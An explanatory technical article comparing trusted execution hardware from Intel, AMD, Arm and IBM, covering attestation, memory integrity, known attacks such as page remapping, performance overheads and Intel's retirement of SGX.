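# Trusted execution hardware from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM

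## What does trusted execution hardware protect, and from whom?

Trusted execution hardware is a set of processor features that prevent a computer's owner from reading or changing the memory of a program or virtual machine that someone else runs on it. Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM have each designed such features. They matter most in the cloud, where companies process their data on machines that another company owns.

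A hospital that keeps its patient records on a rented server can encrypt the disk, so that a thief who steals it cannot read them, and encrypt the connection to its clinics. But when a doctor opens a record, the server has to decrypt it into memory, because an ordinary program cannot work on encrypted text. The record stays readable there while the database uses it, and neither measure protects it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, lists health information among the kinds of data at risk because organizations often encrypt it in storage and on the network but not in memory.

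Several customers usually share one physical server. Software called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and the data center's staff control the hypervisor. The physical machine and its operator's software are called the host, and each virtual machine is called a guest. The hypervisor allocates memory in pages, which are blocks of usually 4 kilobytes, and keeps the tables that record which page belongs to which guest. Because it writes those tables, it can map a guest's page into its own address space and read it. An administrator with access to the hypervisor can do the same, as can an intruder who has broken into it. Li, Yang and colleagues argue in *SoK*, a 2024 survey of server designs, that having to trust the cloud provider completely holds finance, healthcare and government back from using the cloud for sensitive work.

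### The protected area and its boundary

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer in which the processor protects code and data from all software outside it. The hospital would put its database inside one. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a TEE gives some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. These outsiders include other programs on the machine, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Protecting the code matters as much as protecting the data, because an operator who could not read the records might otherwise replace the database program with a version that mails them out, without breaking any encryption.

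The trust boundary separates the components that can break this protection from those that cannot. The components inside it make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which includes all the hardware, firmware (a device's built-in software) and other software that could expose the hospital's records if it were faulty or malicious. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the protection depends on these components, whether or not they have a good record.

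Li and colleagues divide the TCB by supplier. The manufacturer supplies the processor, including its memory encryption engine and microcode, and often some software. The user supplies whatever runs inside the TEE. For the hospital, that means the database, plus an operating system if the TEE holds a whole virtual machine. A smaller TCB generally leaves fewer places for bugs, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can rank designs by TCB size, because most commercial ones are closed source and a stripped-down operating system can make a virtual machine's TCB much smaller than people assume.

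The protection has to start in hardware because each layer of a computer is only as secure as the layers beneath it. The hypervisor sits below the guest's operating system, so a program in the guest cannot protect itself from the hypervisor without help from the processor, which sits below both. For this reason, the Confidential Computing Consortium excludes software-only environments from its scope.

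Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical alternative, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is much slower and cannot by itself show that the machine carried out the right operations. A Trusted Platform Module, the small security chip in many personal computers, protects keys but cannot run arbitrary programs.

### Encryption, integrity and freshness

Inside the processor, data is unencrypted, and the hardware checks each access to keep other software away from it. Most designs encrypt data as it leaves for the memory chips (memory encryption), using a key that the host's software cannot access. A hypervisor that reads the raw page gets only ciphertext. An attacker also gets only ciphertext by tapping the wires between processor and memory, or by chilling a memory module to preserve its contents and moving it to another machine (a cold-boot attack).

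An attacker who cannot read an encrypted page may still be able to overwrite it or swap it with another. Integrity is the guarantee that nobody else has altered or moved protected memory. Freshness is the guarantee that a memory read returns the latest value written and not an old copy.

Without a freshness check, an operator can replace current encrypted data with an older copy, which is called a replay attack. For example, an operator could copy the encrypted page that holds a patient's allergies, wait until a nurse has added penicillin, and then write the old copy back to the same place. The old ciphertext is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the database would return a record with no penicillin allergy, and no error would appear. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes integrity, rollback and replay as grey areas that some vendors cover and others leave out. The designs differ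 largely in this area, and researchers targeted it with physical attacks in 2025 and 2026.

### Remote attestation

All this is worth little if the hospital cannot tell whether the distant server has the hardware at all, or which program the operator has loaded. A dishonest operator could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it a protected one. Remote attestation is the answer: a signed report by which the hardware proves to a distant party what it is running. Details vary by design, but the general procedure, as the Confidential Computing Consortium and Li and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

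1. Before the processor is on sale, the manufacturer gives it an attestation key and endorses that key with a root key of its own.
2. The operator loads the hospital's software into a TEE. The hardware, or firmware from the manufacturer, computes a measurement: a cryptographic hash of the code and settings. A hash is a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same one.
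3. The hospital sends the server a challenge, typically a random number.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, details of the platform and the challenge into a report, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The hospital follows the chain of signatures back to the manufacturer's root key. It checks that the report contains its own challenge, which rules out an old recording, and that the measurement matches the value it expects for its software.
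6. Only now does the hospital release the key that decrypts the patient records. It sends the key through an encrypted channel, which it sets up with a public key included in the report.

The order of the steps matters because, until the last one, the operator has only encrypted records and a program that cannot decrypt them.

Anyone who extracts an attestation key from one processor can sign reports for a machine with no protection, so verifiers need a way to reject leaked keys. Some manufacturers keep the verification keys to themselves or share them with only a few third parties, so some users can't check a signature on their own. Li and colleagues point out that these users must also trust whoever runs the checking service. Designs differ in who signs the report and who can verify it.

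The measurement describes only what the TEE held at the start, and a matching hash does not show that the program is free of flaws. Designs that protect part of a program usually measure that part's initial code and data. Designs that protect a virtual machine usually measure only the firmware that starts first, and rely on that firmware to check the operating system and applications that load later.

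Attackers may be able to exploit anything the measurement omits. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Wilke and others that the measurement in SEV-ES, one of AMD's designs, did not properly cover the addresses where the firmware would sit in memory. An attacker could rearrange the firmware without changing the measurement, then use the firmware to launch malicious code while the report remained valid.

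When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in updatable firmware, an updated machine can produce reports that show the fix, and the hospital can refuse machines whose reports do not. The Confidential Computing Consortium calls this TCB recovery. It works only if some unchangeable part of the TCB remains sound, because that part has to secure the update.

### What the protection leaves out

Trusted execution hardware is not absolutely secure, and the Confidential Computing Consortium does not claim it is. The Consortium's stated goal is to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", though it acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions may judge this differently.

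Most obviously, the designs do not guarantee that the hospital's database will stay available, because the operator owns the machine and can switch it off. Li and colleagues remark that crashing a TEE is the least such an adversary could do. The hardware also does not fix flaws in the code it protects. If a flaw in the database lets a crafted query return other patients' records, the processor will still run the program, and its measurement will match the expected value.

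Side channels are harder to reason about. A side channel is indirect evidence of what a program is doing, such as its running time or power use. Vendors typically don't claim to protect against side channels that arise from the processor's inner workings, such as its caches.

The Confidential Computing Consortium uses a simplified example from elliptic curve cryptography to show how a program's power use and running time can leak a secret. Multiplying a point P on a curve by a secret number n gives another point, Q = nP, and nobody can feasibly work out n from P and Q. A naive program goes through n in binary, doubling for each 0, and doubling and then adding for each 1. If n is 1011, the power trace shows a double and an add, then a double alone, then a double and an add twice more. Someone with a meter on the power supply can read off the secret without touching the memory. Running time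 alone reveals the proportion of 1s, which shortens a brute-force search. The fix is a dummy addition after each 0, so that both kinds of digit take the same time and power. Programmers have to make this fix themselves, so the consortium spreads responsibility across TEE vendors, other suppliers and application developers.

The consortium decides which physical attacks are in scope by how much effort they take. It says confidential computing should address cold memory extraction, monitoring of the wires between processor and memory, and malicious devices plugged into a port. It excludes scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope, which require long or invasive access. It also excludes tampering at the chip factory or while the manufacturer generates the keys. Individual vendors set their own limits, which don't always match.

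### The consortium and the designs

The Confidential Computing Consortium is a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. It defines confidential computing as protecting data while a program works on it, by running that program inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. The consortium added the word "attested" in a 2022 revision. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) announced the formation on 17 October 2019, with Intel and Arm among the founding premier members. The consortium announced in June 2020 that AMD and Nvidia were joining (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2020). It defines terms and hosts open-source projects, such as the Open Enclave SDK, a toolkit for writing programs that run on several companies' TEEs. The companies own the chip designs, and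 the consortium does not rank those designs.

IBM's place in the consortium is unclear because IBM owns Red Hat, a founding premier member. The Linux Foundation's *New Cross-Industry Effort to Advance Computational Trust and Security* (2019), published in August, named both companies and quoted an IBM vice president as proud to join. The October list included Red Hat but not IBM. IBM (2024) counts itself among the companies that formed the consortium, but its list is weak evidence because it also includes AMD, which joined in 2020.

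By 2025, IBM was very probably a member of the Confidential Computing Consortium in its own right. The consortium's *Welcome to the 2025 May Newsletter* (2025) lists IBM among the members that took part in a conference, and an IBM manager had become chair of the outreach committee a few months before. IBM could not have been a member through its subsidiary Red Hat, because under the consortium's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2025), a membership covers the signing company and its majority-owned subsidiaries, but not its parent.

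The companies' designs differ most visibly in how much they protect as one unit. Arm's TrustZone splits a chip into a normal part and a secure part. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, a region inside one ordinary program. Intel is retiring SGX, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that the coming Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon server processors will be the last to support it. The other designs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), though Intel calls it a trust domain and Arm calls it a realm.

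Li and colleagues exclude TrustZone from their survey because it gives remote users no secure measurement of what is running, so on its own it does not meet the "attested" requirement in the consortium's definition. IBM introduced Secure Execution with its z15 and LinuxONE III mainframes. The table gives the year Arm announced CCA, since other companies build most of the chips that use Arm's designs.

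| Design | Company | First hardware | Unit protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Arm | before 2010 | half a chip |
| SGX | Intel | 2015 | part of a program |
| SEV, later extended as SEV-ES and SEV-SNP | AMD | 2017 (SEV), 2021 (SEV-SNP) | virtual machine |
| Secure Execution | IBM | 2019 | virtual machine |
| CCA | Arm | announced 2021 | virtual machine |
| TDX | Intel | 2023 | virtual machine |

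## Why did the industry move from enclaves to whole virtual machines?

The two oldest designs, TrustZone and SGX, did not suit most cloud customers, who wanted to move their existing software onto rented servers without rewriting it. Confidential VMs let them do that, but they have a much larger TCB.

### TrustZone and its single secure world

TrustZone gives a processor core two states, which Arm calls the Secure world and the Normal world. On a phone, Android and its apps run in the Normal world. A small trusted operating system and a few programs that handle fingerprints or payment keys run in the Secure world. Every memory request carries an extra bit that marks which world it comes from, and the hardware blocks Normal-world requests for Secure memory. When an app needs a payment signed, Android executes a special instruction that switches the core into the Secure world at a fixed entry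 point.

TrustZone suits a phone because one company decides what goes into the Secure world. The device maker installs the trusted operating system at the factory, and the chip checks the maker's signature on it every time the phone starts. On a rented server, customers who do not trust one another would have to share the Secure world. Each would also need the server's owner to install its code, and the owner is the party the hospital wants to shut out. TrustZone also doesn't require memory encryption, so someone who taps the memory wires may be able to read Secure memory.

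### How an SGX enclave works

With SGX, each program can have a protected region of its own, so customers don't have to share a secure world. Intel introduced it in 2015 with the sixth generation of its Core processors, according to the encyclopedia article *Software Guard Extensions*. An enclave works like this:

1. When the machine starts, its firmware reserves a range of memory for enclaves. The processor blocks all ordinary software from that range, including the operating system and the hypervisor, and encrypts what it writes there.
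2. The operating system asks the processor to create an enclave and load the program's code and starting data into reserved pages. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, at which address the program expects it, and whether the program may write to it or execute it.
3. The processor adds the pages to a running hash as they load. Once loading ends, it fixes the hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement, and allows the program to start.
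4. When code tries to use an enclave page, the processor checks its ownership record. It allows the access only if the running code belongs to the enclave that owns the page and the address matches.
5. Outside code enters through a special instruction that leads only to entry points the developer has chosen. It cannot jump into the middle of a function, past a password check for example.
6. If an error or interrupt stops the enclave partway, the processor saves its registers (the small stores that hold the values in current use) inside the enclave's own memory. It then clears them and hands control to the operating system.

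The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and handles its files and network connections. It can stop the enclave but cannot read its memory, so the whole operating system is outside the TCB. The TCB contains only the processor, the code in the enclave and a few system enclaves. These system enclaves start and attest the others, according to the documentation of Gramine, a tool for running ordinary Linux programs in enclaves.

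### Enclave memory, before and after 2021

Early SGX processors reserved about 128 MB for enclaves, but programs could use only about 93 MB of it. Much of the rest held an integrity tree, which gave SGX freshness. For every 64-byte block of memory, the hardware kept a counter that went up with each write, and an authentication code calculated from the block, its counter and a secret key. These alone would not catch an operator who saved a block with its counter and code and later put all three back. The hardware therefore protected the counters with further levels of counters, and kept the top level inside the processor, where the operator could not reach it. An old copy of the patient's allergy page would not have matched the counters above it, so the processor would have detected the replay.

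The tree slowed memory reads, because a single read could require several more to check the counters. Programs also slowed down when they outgrew the reserved memory, because the operating system had to move encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and back. In CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features*, Intel security architect Ron Perez described this traffic as a major cause of slow performance.

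The Ice Lake generation brought SGX to Intel's mainstream servers in 2021, with enclaves of up to 1 TB, large enough for a database of patient records. The limit on the Xeon E-2200, a processor for small servers, was 256 MB, CRN reported. To reach the new size, Intel gave up the integrity tree, which had protected the smaller enclaves against replay. The processor still kept other software away from enclave pages, so a malicious hypervisor gained little from the change. But someone with physical access to the memory could now put back an old block undetected, and researchers later built attacks that exploited this.

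### AMD's first encrypted virtual machines

AMD's design protected whole virtual machines from the start. SEV arrived in 2017 with the first EPYC server processors. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, manages a key for each guest, and the memory controller encrypts the guest's pages with that key. The guest's operating system needs some changes, but the programs running on it need none.

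The first version of SEV encrypted only memory. Whenever a guest paused and the hypervisor took over, which is called an exit, the processor left the guest's registers where the hypervisor could read and change them. Registers can hold part of an encryption key or a line from a patient's record. SEV-ES fixed this by encrypting the registers at each exit. The guest then has to use a shared page to pass the few values the hypervisor needs.

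Neither SEV nor SEV-ES stopped the hypervisor from remapping a guest's pages. The guest's operating system translates a program's address into a guest address, and a table controlled by the hypervisor translates that into a location in the memory chips. The hypervisor could change its table at any time, and the processor did not check whether the guest had agreed. The page stayed in the same place in the chips, encrypted with the same guest's key, so it decrypted correctly at its new guest address.

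Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC turned this into an attack in *SEVered* (2018). The attacker controls the hypervisor, and the guest runs a network service such as a web server. The attacker repeatedly requests a file and tracks which pages the server uses to work out which one holds the file. The attacker then points that page's address at a different page of the same guest and requests the file again. The server reads the substituted page, the processor decrypts it, and the server sends the contents over the network. By repeating this, the researchers could extract all of a guest's memory in plaintext without breaking the encryption.

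SGX's ownership record would have blocked this substitution. AMD added a comparable check in SEV-SNP, and Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA have their own versions.

### Less rewriting, more code to trust

A developer can use SGX by splitting a program or wrapping it whole. To split its database, the hospital would have to pick out the functions that handle records, move them into an enclave and define every call across the boundary. Code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so it has to leave the enclave to read a file or send a message, and then check whatever comes back. Wrapping avoids most of this work. A tool such as Gramine puts the whole program into the enclave with a library that stands in for the operating system. But the TCB then includes the whole database and the library, and the program can use only the system functions that the library supports.

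*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) names this programming effort as a main reason cloud users did not adopt enclaves widely. This is the paper's interpretation of the market, not a measured result, but Intel also advertises TDX as a simpler way to port existing applications. With a confidential VM, the hospital can install the same database as before, as long as its operating system supports the hardware.

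It also has to trust that operating system. Misono and colleagues counted the lines of code in the software TCB of both designs. A Linux kernel in its default guest configuration had about 2.3 million lines. The firmware that starts the guest added 206,000 lines for SEV-SNP and 764,000 for TDX. The chip makers' own security firmware added only 29,000 lines for AMD and 45,000 for Intel's TDX module. For AMD, the kernel made up about nine-tenths of the total.

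An intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel can read every record in the confidential VM. If the database's sensitive functions ran in an SGX enclave instead, an intruder who controlled the operating system still couldn't read the enclave's memory. The kernel also now receives device data, interrupts and some information about the processor through a hypervisor that may be hostile, but much of Linux was written when developers could assume the hypervisor was trustworthy.

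Still, line counts exaggerate the difference in risk. Misono and colleagues found 49 publicly listed vulnerabilities for AMD's three SEV versions and nine for TDX up to June 2024. Of these, 31 were in the firmware, where a smaller guest operating system would not have helped. Users can also shrink the guest. Gramine-TDX replaces Linux with a library built to run one application, and Asterinas is a compact operating system written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. AMD and Intel both offer ways to divide a confidential VM into isolated parts, though software support for these features was immature when Misono and colleagues reviewed it. One research project, VEIL, uses AMD's feature to create enclaves inside the guest.

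### What a confidential VM costs in speed

Misono and colleagues compared confidential VMs with ordinary virtual machines on the same hardware, using a fourth-generation AMD EPYC and a fifth-generation Intel Xeon. Intel lent them the TDX machine and approved the results for publication. The researchers did not test SGX, so their results show the overhead of moving from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one, but not whether an enclave would be faster.

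| Workload | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Memory benchmarks, average | 7% slower | 4% slower |
| Image classification, one virtual processor | 4% longer | 3% longer |
| BERT language model, largest virtual machine | 16% lower throughput | 18% lower throughput |
| Scientific calculations, waiting threads asleep | 41% longer | 73% longer |
| Scientific calculations, waiting threads active | 12% longer | 6% longer |
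| Web server with encrypted connections | 10% lower throughput | 31% lower throughput |
| Heavy network traffic (TCP) | 21% lower throughput | 60% lower throughput |
| First use of 32 GB of memory | 59% longer | 92% longer |
| Start-up with 64 GB of memory | 102% or 231% longer, depending on the kernel | 394% longer |

Encryption accounts for little of this. It added about 16 nanoseconds to a memory read on either machine, and ordinary computation lost only a few percent. Exits, in which an instruction hands control to the hypervisor, slowed down much more, taking on average 240% longer in a SEV-SNP guest and 472% longer in a TDX guest. Most programs exit too rarely for this to matter, but some constantly put their threads to sleep and wake them. BERT, running on the largest TDX guest, called the hypervisor almost 100,000 times a second. When Misono and colleagues kept idle virtual processors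 spinning instead of sleeping, BERT's performance loss fell to 2.3% on the AMD machine and 4.3% on the Intel one. But an idle guest then occupies its processors fully, so the host cannot assign them to other guests.

Network traffic was slow for a different reason. A network card cannot access a confidential VM's private memory, so the guest has to copy all data through a shared buffer. On the Intel machine, throughput fell from 302 to 120 gigabits per second. An ordinary virtual machine that had to copy its data in the same way reached only 130, so copying caused nearly all of the loss. AMD and Intel have since designed ways for trusted devices to access private memory directly, but neither test machine supported them. The percentage loss was larger with TDX partly because the Intel machine started from a higher speed. The ordinary virtual machine on the AMD system reached only 91 gigabits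 per second.

Memory is slow on first use because the guest must accept each page before using it. A second program that used the same 32 GB ran within 5% of normal speed. A TDX guest with 64 GB took 15.9 seconds to start, compared with 3.2 seconds for an ordinary guest. Slow starts matter little to a hospital database that runs for months, but they could rule out a service that creates a new virtual machine for every request. These numbers are probably out of date, because the tests used early software that AMD and Intel were still patching.

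### Intel retires SGX

Intel dropped SGX from personal computers first, removing it from the 11th and 12th generations of Core processors in 2021. Intel said it was "full steam ahead" with SGX on servers, and stated on an undated support page that it had no plans to retire SGX from the Xeon Scalable line.

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would retire SGX after the Diamond Rapids generation and made TDX the center of its confidential computing work. The company will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, as Roach (2026) reports in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*.

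According to Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era", 2026), one of Intel's main arguments for ending SGX was the spread of TDX among cloud providers. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Alibaba and Volcano Cloud all sell services based on TDX. *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, treats the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies nine years earlier. That is a fair judgment of the unit of protection, but AMD's early versions were weaker than SGX against a malicious hypervisor, and AMD did not fix the remapping problem until 2021.

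SGX users will lose the ability to protect and attest one small component separately from the operating system around it. A company that keeps only its signing keys in an enclave can currently prove to a customer exactly which code handles them, and its own system administrators cannot read them. If the company simply moved to TDX, the guest's kernel and anyone who controls it would be inside the trust boundary. Antipov expects that organizations using SGX to verify particular components will have to redesign their protection. Intel has published a guide for moving to TDX and to confidential containers, which package an application to run inside a confidential VM. Server users will not lose freshness protection by moving, because SGX on servers has lacked it since 2021.

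TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation reports, so Intel will need another way to sign them on processors after Diamond Rapids.

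## How does each design keep the hypervisor out of a virtual machine?

Suppose the hospital's database runs in a confidential VM and keeps a patient's allergies at guest address A. The hypervisor's table maps that address to location X in the memory chips. An intruder who controls the hypervisor changes the table so that A maps to location Y, which holds another page of the same guest. This attack worked on AMD's early designs because the same key decrypts both pages.

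All four current designs block the substitution, but in different ways. AMD leaves the hypervisor in control of its table and has the processor check the result against a second table. Intel and Arm move control of the table for private memory from the hypervisor to a small piece of trusted software. IBM relies on trusted firmware that also decrypts the guest when it starts.

### AMD SEV-SNP checks every translation

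AMD designed SEV and SEV-ES for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious. It designed SEV-SNP for a malicious hypervisor that may be working with the host's firmware, its devices and other guests (AMD, 2020).

Its main addition is the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory that a guest might use. The entry records who owns the page: the hypervisor, a particular guest or the AMD Secure Processor. For a guest's page, it also records the guest address where the page belongs. Each entry takes 16 bytes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, so a server with 1 TB of memory needs about 4 GB for the table. No software can write to the table directly. The hypervisor can assign pages and take them back only through special instructions, which leave a trace that the guest can detect:

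1. The hypervisor edits its own table so that A leads to Y. Nothing stops this edit.
2. The database reads A. The processor follows the tables to Y and looks up Y's entry in the Reverse Map Table.
3. The entry gives Y's guest address as B. Because B is not A, the processor denies the access and raises an exception.
4. The hypervisor tries again, this time using the special instruction to reassign Y to the guest at address A. The processor makes the change but marks Y as not validated.
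5. The database reads A again. The addresses now match, but Y is not validated, so the processor raises an exception inside the guest.
6. The guest's kernel validated A when it started, so this exception can only mean that the hypervisor has tampered with the page. The kernel can shut the guest down.

The last step depends on the guest's software, because only the guest can validate its pages. A kernel that validated A twice would accept the substitute. AMD suggests that a kernel either validate all its memory at start-up and refuse later validation requests, or keep a list of the addresses it has validated.

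The same table stops the hypervisor from writing an old copy of the allergy page over the current one, because the processor lets only a page's owner write to it. The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads, because they return only ciphertext. The hypervisor sometimes needs to move a page, for example to disk when memory runs short. The Secure Processor then computes an authentication tag for the page and stores the tag and the page's guest address where no other component can write. When the page comes back, the Secure Processor checks its contents and address.

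A hypervisor can also harm a guest by giving it false information about the machine. When a guest queries the processor's features, the hypervisor usually intercepts the query and supplies the result. If it understates the space needed to save the registers, the guest may reserve too little memory, and the processor will then write past the end of the reserved area. With SEV-SNP, a guest can have the Secure Processor check these results.

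The Secure Processor also measures the guest's starting pages and signs the attestation report. The measurement includes each page's guest address, which SEV-ES did not properly cover. The signing key comes from hashing a secret in the chip together with the version numbers of the trusted firmware, so a machine with old firmware cannot produce a newer version's key. The hospital can therefore tell from the signature whether the operator has installed a fix. A SEV-SNP guest can request a report at any time, whereas earlier versions of SEV could attest a guest only at launch.

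### Intel TDX puts a software module in charge

Intel performs its check in software called the TDX module, which Intel signs and which runs in a dedicated processor mode, Secure-Arbitration Mode. The module sits in reserved memory that the hypervisor cannot access. It handles every switch between a guest and the hypervisor, and protects the guest's registers during the switch. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the module based on Intel's public documents and source code.

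Each guest has two address-translation tables, one for memory it shares with the host and one for private memory. Only the module can change the private table, so the hypervisor cannot redirect a private address without calling the module to request the change.

The TDX module records which physical pages are in use and checks each request against that record, so it will not place Y at A while Y is the guest's page at B. The hypervisor could instead have the module remove X and add an unused page at A, but the guest must explicitly accept an added page before using it. A kernel that accepted A at start-up should refuse to accept it again. TDX therefore depends on the guest's kernel for this protection, much as SEV-SNP does.

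A hypervisor on an Intel machine might bypass the page tables and try to access a trust domain's memory directly. To guard against this, the memory controller stores an ownership bit with each 64-byte block. Software outside Secure-Arbitration Mode gets only zeros when it reads a block that belongs to a trust domain, whereas a hypervisor on an AMD machine gets ciphertext. If software outside that mode overwrites the block, the controller clears the bit, and the processor can detect the change when the guest next reads the block.

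TDX encrypts each guest's private memory with a separate 128-bit key, which the processor generates and never reveals to software. The ownership bit protects against software attacks, but someone with direct access to the memory chips could alter the bit along with the data. TDX therefore has an optional mode that stores an authentication code with each block. The processor can use the code to detect altered data, but according to Cheng and colleagues, this does not stop an attacker from physically restoring an old block together with its old code.

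Intel publishes the source code of the module and its loaders. A customer can read the code but still has to trust that the signed program was built from it.

For attestation, the module produces a report on the guest, and an SGX enclave called the Quoting Enclave checks and signs it. The signed result includes a certificate chain that leads to Intel, which also runs a service that supplies certificates and lists of revoked keys. SGX is therefore part of every trust domain's TCB, even if the customer never uses an enclave. AMD uses a separate security processor to sign reports without SGX.

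### Arm CCA adds two worlds

CCA keeps TrustZone's two worlds and adds a Realm world for confidential VMs and a Root world for the small monitor program that controls the other three.

*Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains how the processor separates the four worlds. A granule protection table assigns each page-sized block of memory, or granule, to one world, and only the Root monitor can change the table. On every memory access, after address translation, the hardware checks whether the current world may use that granule. It also checks accesses by devices that reach memory without going through the processor's cores. If the hypervisor maps X into its own address space and tries to read the patient's allergies, the check fails and the hardware blocks the access before any data leaves memory.

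The Realm Management Monitor, a program in the Realm world, blocks the page swap because it owns the tables that translate each realm's addresses. The granule table can't block it, since it records only which world a granule belongs to, and X and Y both belong to the Realm world. As in TDX, the hypervisor has to request every change. An Nvidia developer, ianm-nv (2026), in *[linux-nvidia-6.17] Add ARM CCA host support*, proposed Linux changes that show how the requests work. When a realm needs more private memory, the hypervisor hands over a fresh page, and the Realm Management Monitor fills it with zeros before the realm can use it, so the hypervisor can't choose what the page contains. After the realm has started, changing whether an address counts as usable memory requires the realm's approval.

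The hardware keeps the hypervisor out of the Realm world, while firmware keeps realms apart from one another and keeps each memory page at its assigned address. The designers chose this division to avoid complex hardware, according to a description of CCA published by USENIX, an association of computing researchers. But this means a bug in the Realm Management Monitor could expose every realm on the machine. The reference code for both this monitor and the Root monitor is public, but a chip maker or cloud provider may install a modified version.

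A CCA attestation report has two signed parts. The Realm Management Monitor signs the part that contains the realm's measurement. A protected component of the chip signs the other part, which describes the platform and its firmware and includes a hash of the monitor's public key. The hash prevents anyone from attaching a realm's measurement to another machine's platform report. The hospital traces the platform signature back to the chip's manufacturer, which is usually not Arm.

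### IBM Secure Execution encrypts the guest before it arrives

With Secure Execution, which runs on IBM's Z and LinuxONE mainframes, the hospital can put secrets in the starting image. In the other three designs, the operator loads a starting image that anyone can read, and the hospital sends its secrets only after attestation.

Each mainframe has a private key embedded in its hardware. IBM supplies the matching public key in a signed file called a host key document. The hospital encrypts its image with its own key and places that key in the image's header. It then encrypts the header so that only the chosen mainframe can open it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a header can have slots for several machines, which lets the same image run on any of them. The hypervisor receives the image but cannot decrypt it, because only the ultravisor, a layer of trusted firmware, can use the mainframe's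 private key. The ultravisor decrypts the image inside protected memory.

Once the guest is running, the ultravisor controls its pages, and the hardware blocks the hypervisor from accessing them directly. The hypervisor still decides when to move pages to disk, and it might try the swap then. To move the allergy page, it has to call the ultravisor, which encrypts the page and keeps the data needed to check it later. If the hypervisor then returns a different page at address A, the check fails and the ultravisor does not give the page to the guest.

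The first machines with Secure Execution, the z15 and LinuxONE III, had no remote attestation. The hospital could rely on the encryption alone, because a machine without the right private key could not start the image. IBM added attestation with the z16 and LinuxONE Emperor 4, using a keyed hash instead of a signed report. The hospital creates a secret key, encrypts it for the mainframe and sends it with the request. The ultravisor decrypts the key and uses it to compute a hash of the measurement, which the hospital compares with its own calculation. Nobody without the key could produce the right hash. The hospital trusts the result because IBM signed the host key document.

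IBM's second design, the Protected Execution Facility, runs on Power processors, and its trusted firmware is also called an ultravisor. A guest starts as an ordinary virtual machine and then calls the ultravisor to move it into secure memory. The ultravisor checks the guest's integrity and decrypts a passphrase for its disk, using a secret that a Trusted Platform Module releases only if the machine has started correctly. IBM released this firmware as open source, but the mainframe's ultravisor is proprietary.

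### Letting a device inside the boundary

A GPU running an AI model normally sits outside all these boundaries, so a guest has to exchange data with it through shared memory. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO let a guest admit a device and give it direct access to private memory. Both use TDISP, an industry protocol for attaching devices to confidential VMs, and Arm's equivalent, which Mordaunt describes, follows the same sequence. The device first presents certificates and measurements of its firmware, and the guest, or a verifier acting for it, compares them with the expected values. If the guest consents, the trusted firmware assigns the device to that guest alone, and the processor and the device encrypt the link between them. The GPU can then read the model and the patient records at full speed, while the hypervisor and other guests cannot read them. If someone later tampers with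 the device's configuration, the device enters an error state and stays there until a reset, which erases the confidential data. Admitting a GPU also adds its hardware and firmware to the guest's TCB.

### Where CCA is available

Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs are already common in the cloud, but Arm's CCA is only starting to appear there. The March 2026 version of *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025), a proposal for checking academic results, names TDX and SEV-SNP as the two mature, widely available technologies for protecting whole virtual machines.

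Two server processors with CCA have reached the market since then. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has CCA (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025, *Announcing Cobalt 200*) and encrypts memory by default. Virtual machines on this chip became available in November 2026 with up to 128 virtual processors, according to *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's Vera also has CCA, unlike its predecessor, Grace. Nvidia had begun delivering Vera by early September (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres*). Fujitsu planned Monaka, its own Arm server chip with CCA, for 2027.

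A customer who rents a machine with one of these chips gets a realm only if the cloud provider also installs the firmware, runs a hypervisor that can create realms and offers them as a service. Bilgin and Stemen presented CCA as a feature of the chip and did not announce such a service. In April 2026, before the Cobalt 200 machines went on sale, Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* referred to SEV-SNP and TDX. It is therefore unclear whether Azure customers can run realms.

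The Linux software was also unfinished in 2026. Price's *[PATCH v14 00/44] arm64*, posted in May, is the fourteenth version of the changes that would let KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, host realms. Nvidia had adapted an earlier version for Vera in January. Red Hat's *[RHEL10.1] Basic support of ARM CCA guest* describes guest support in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 as a technology preview.

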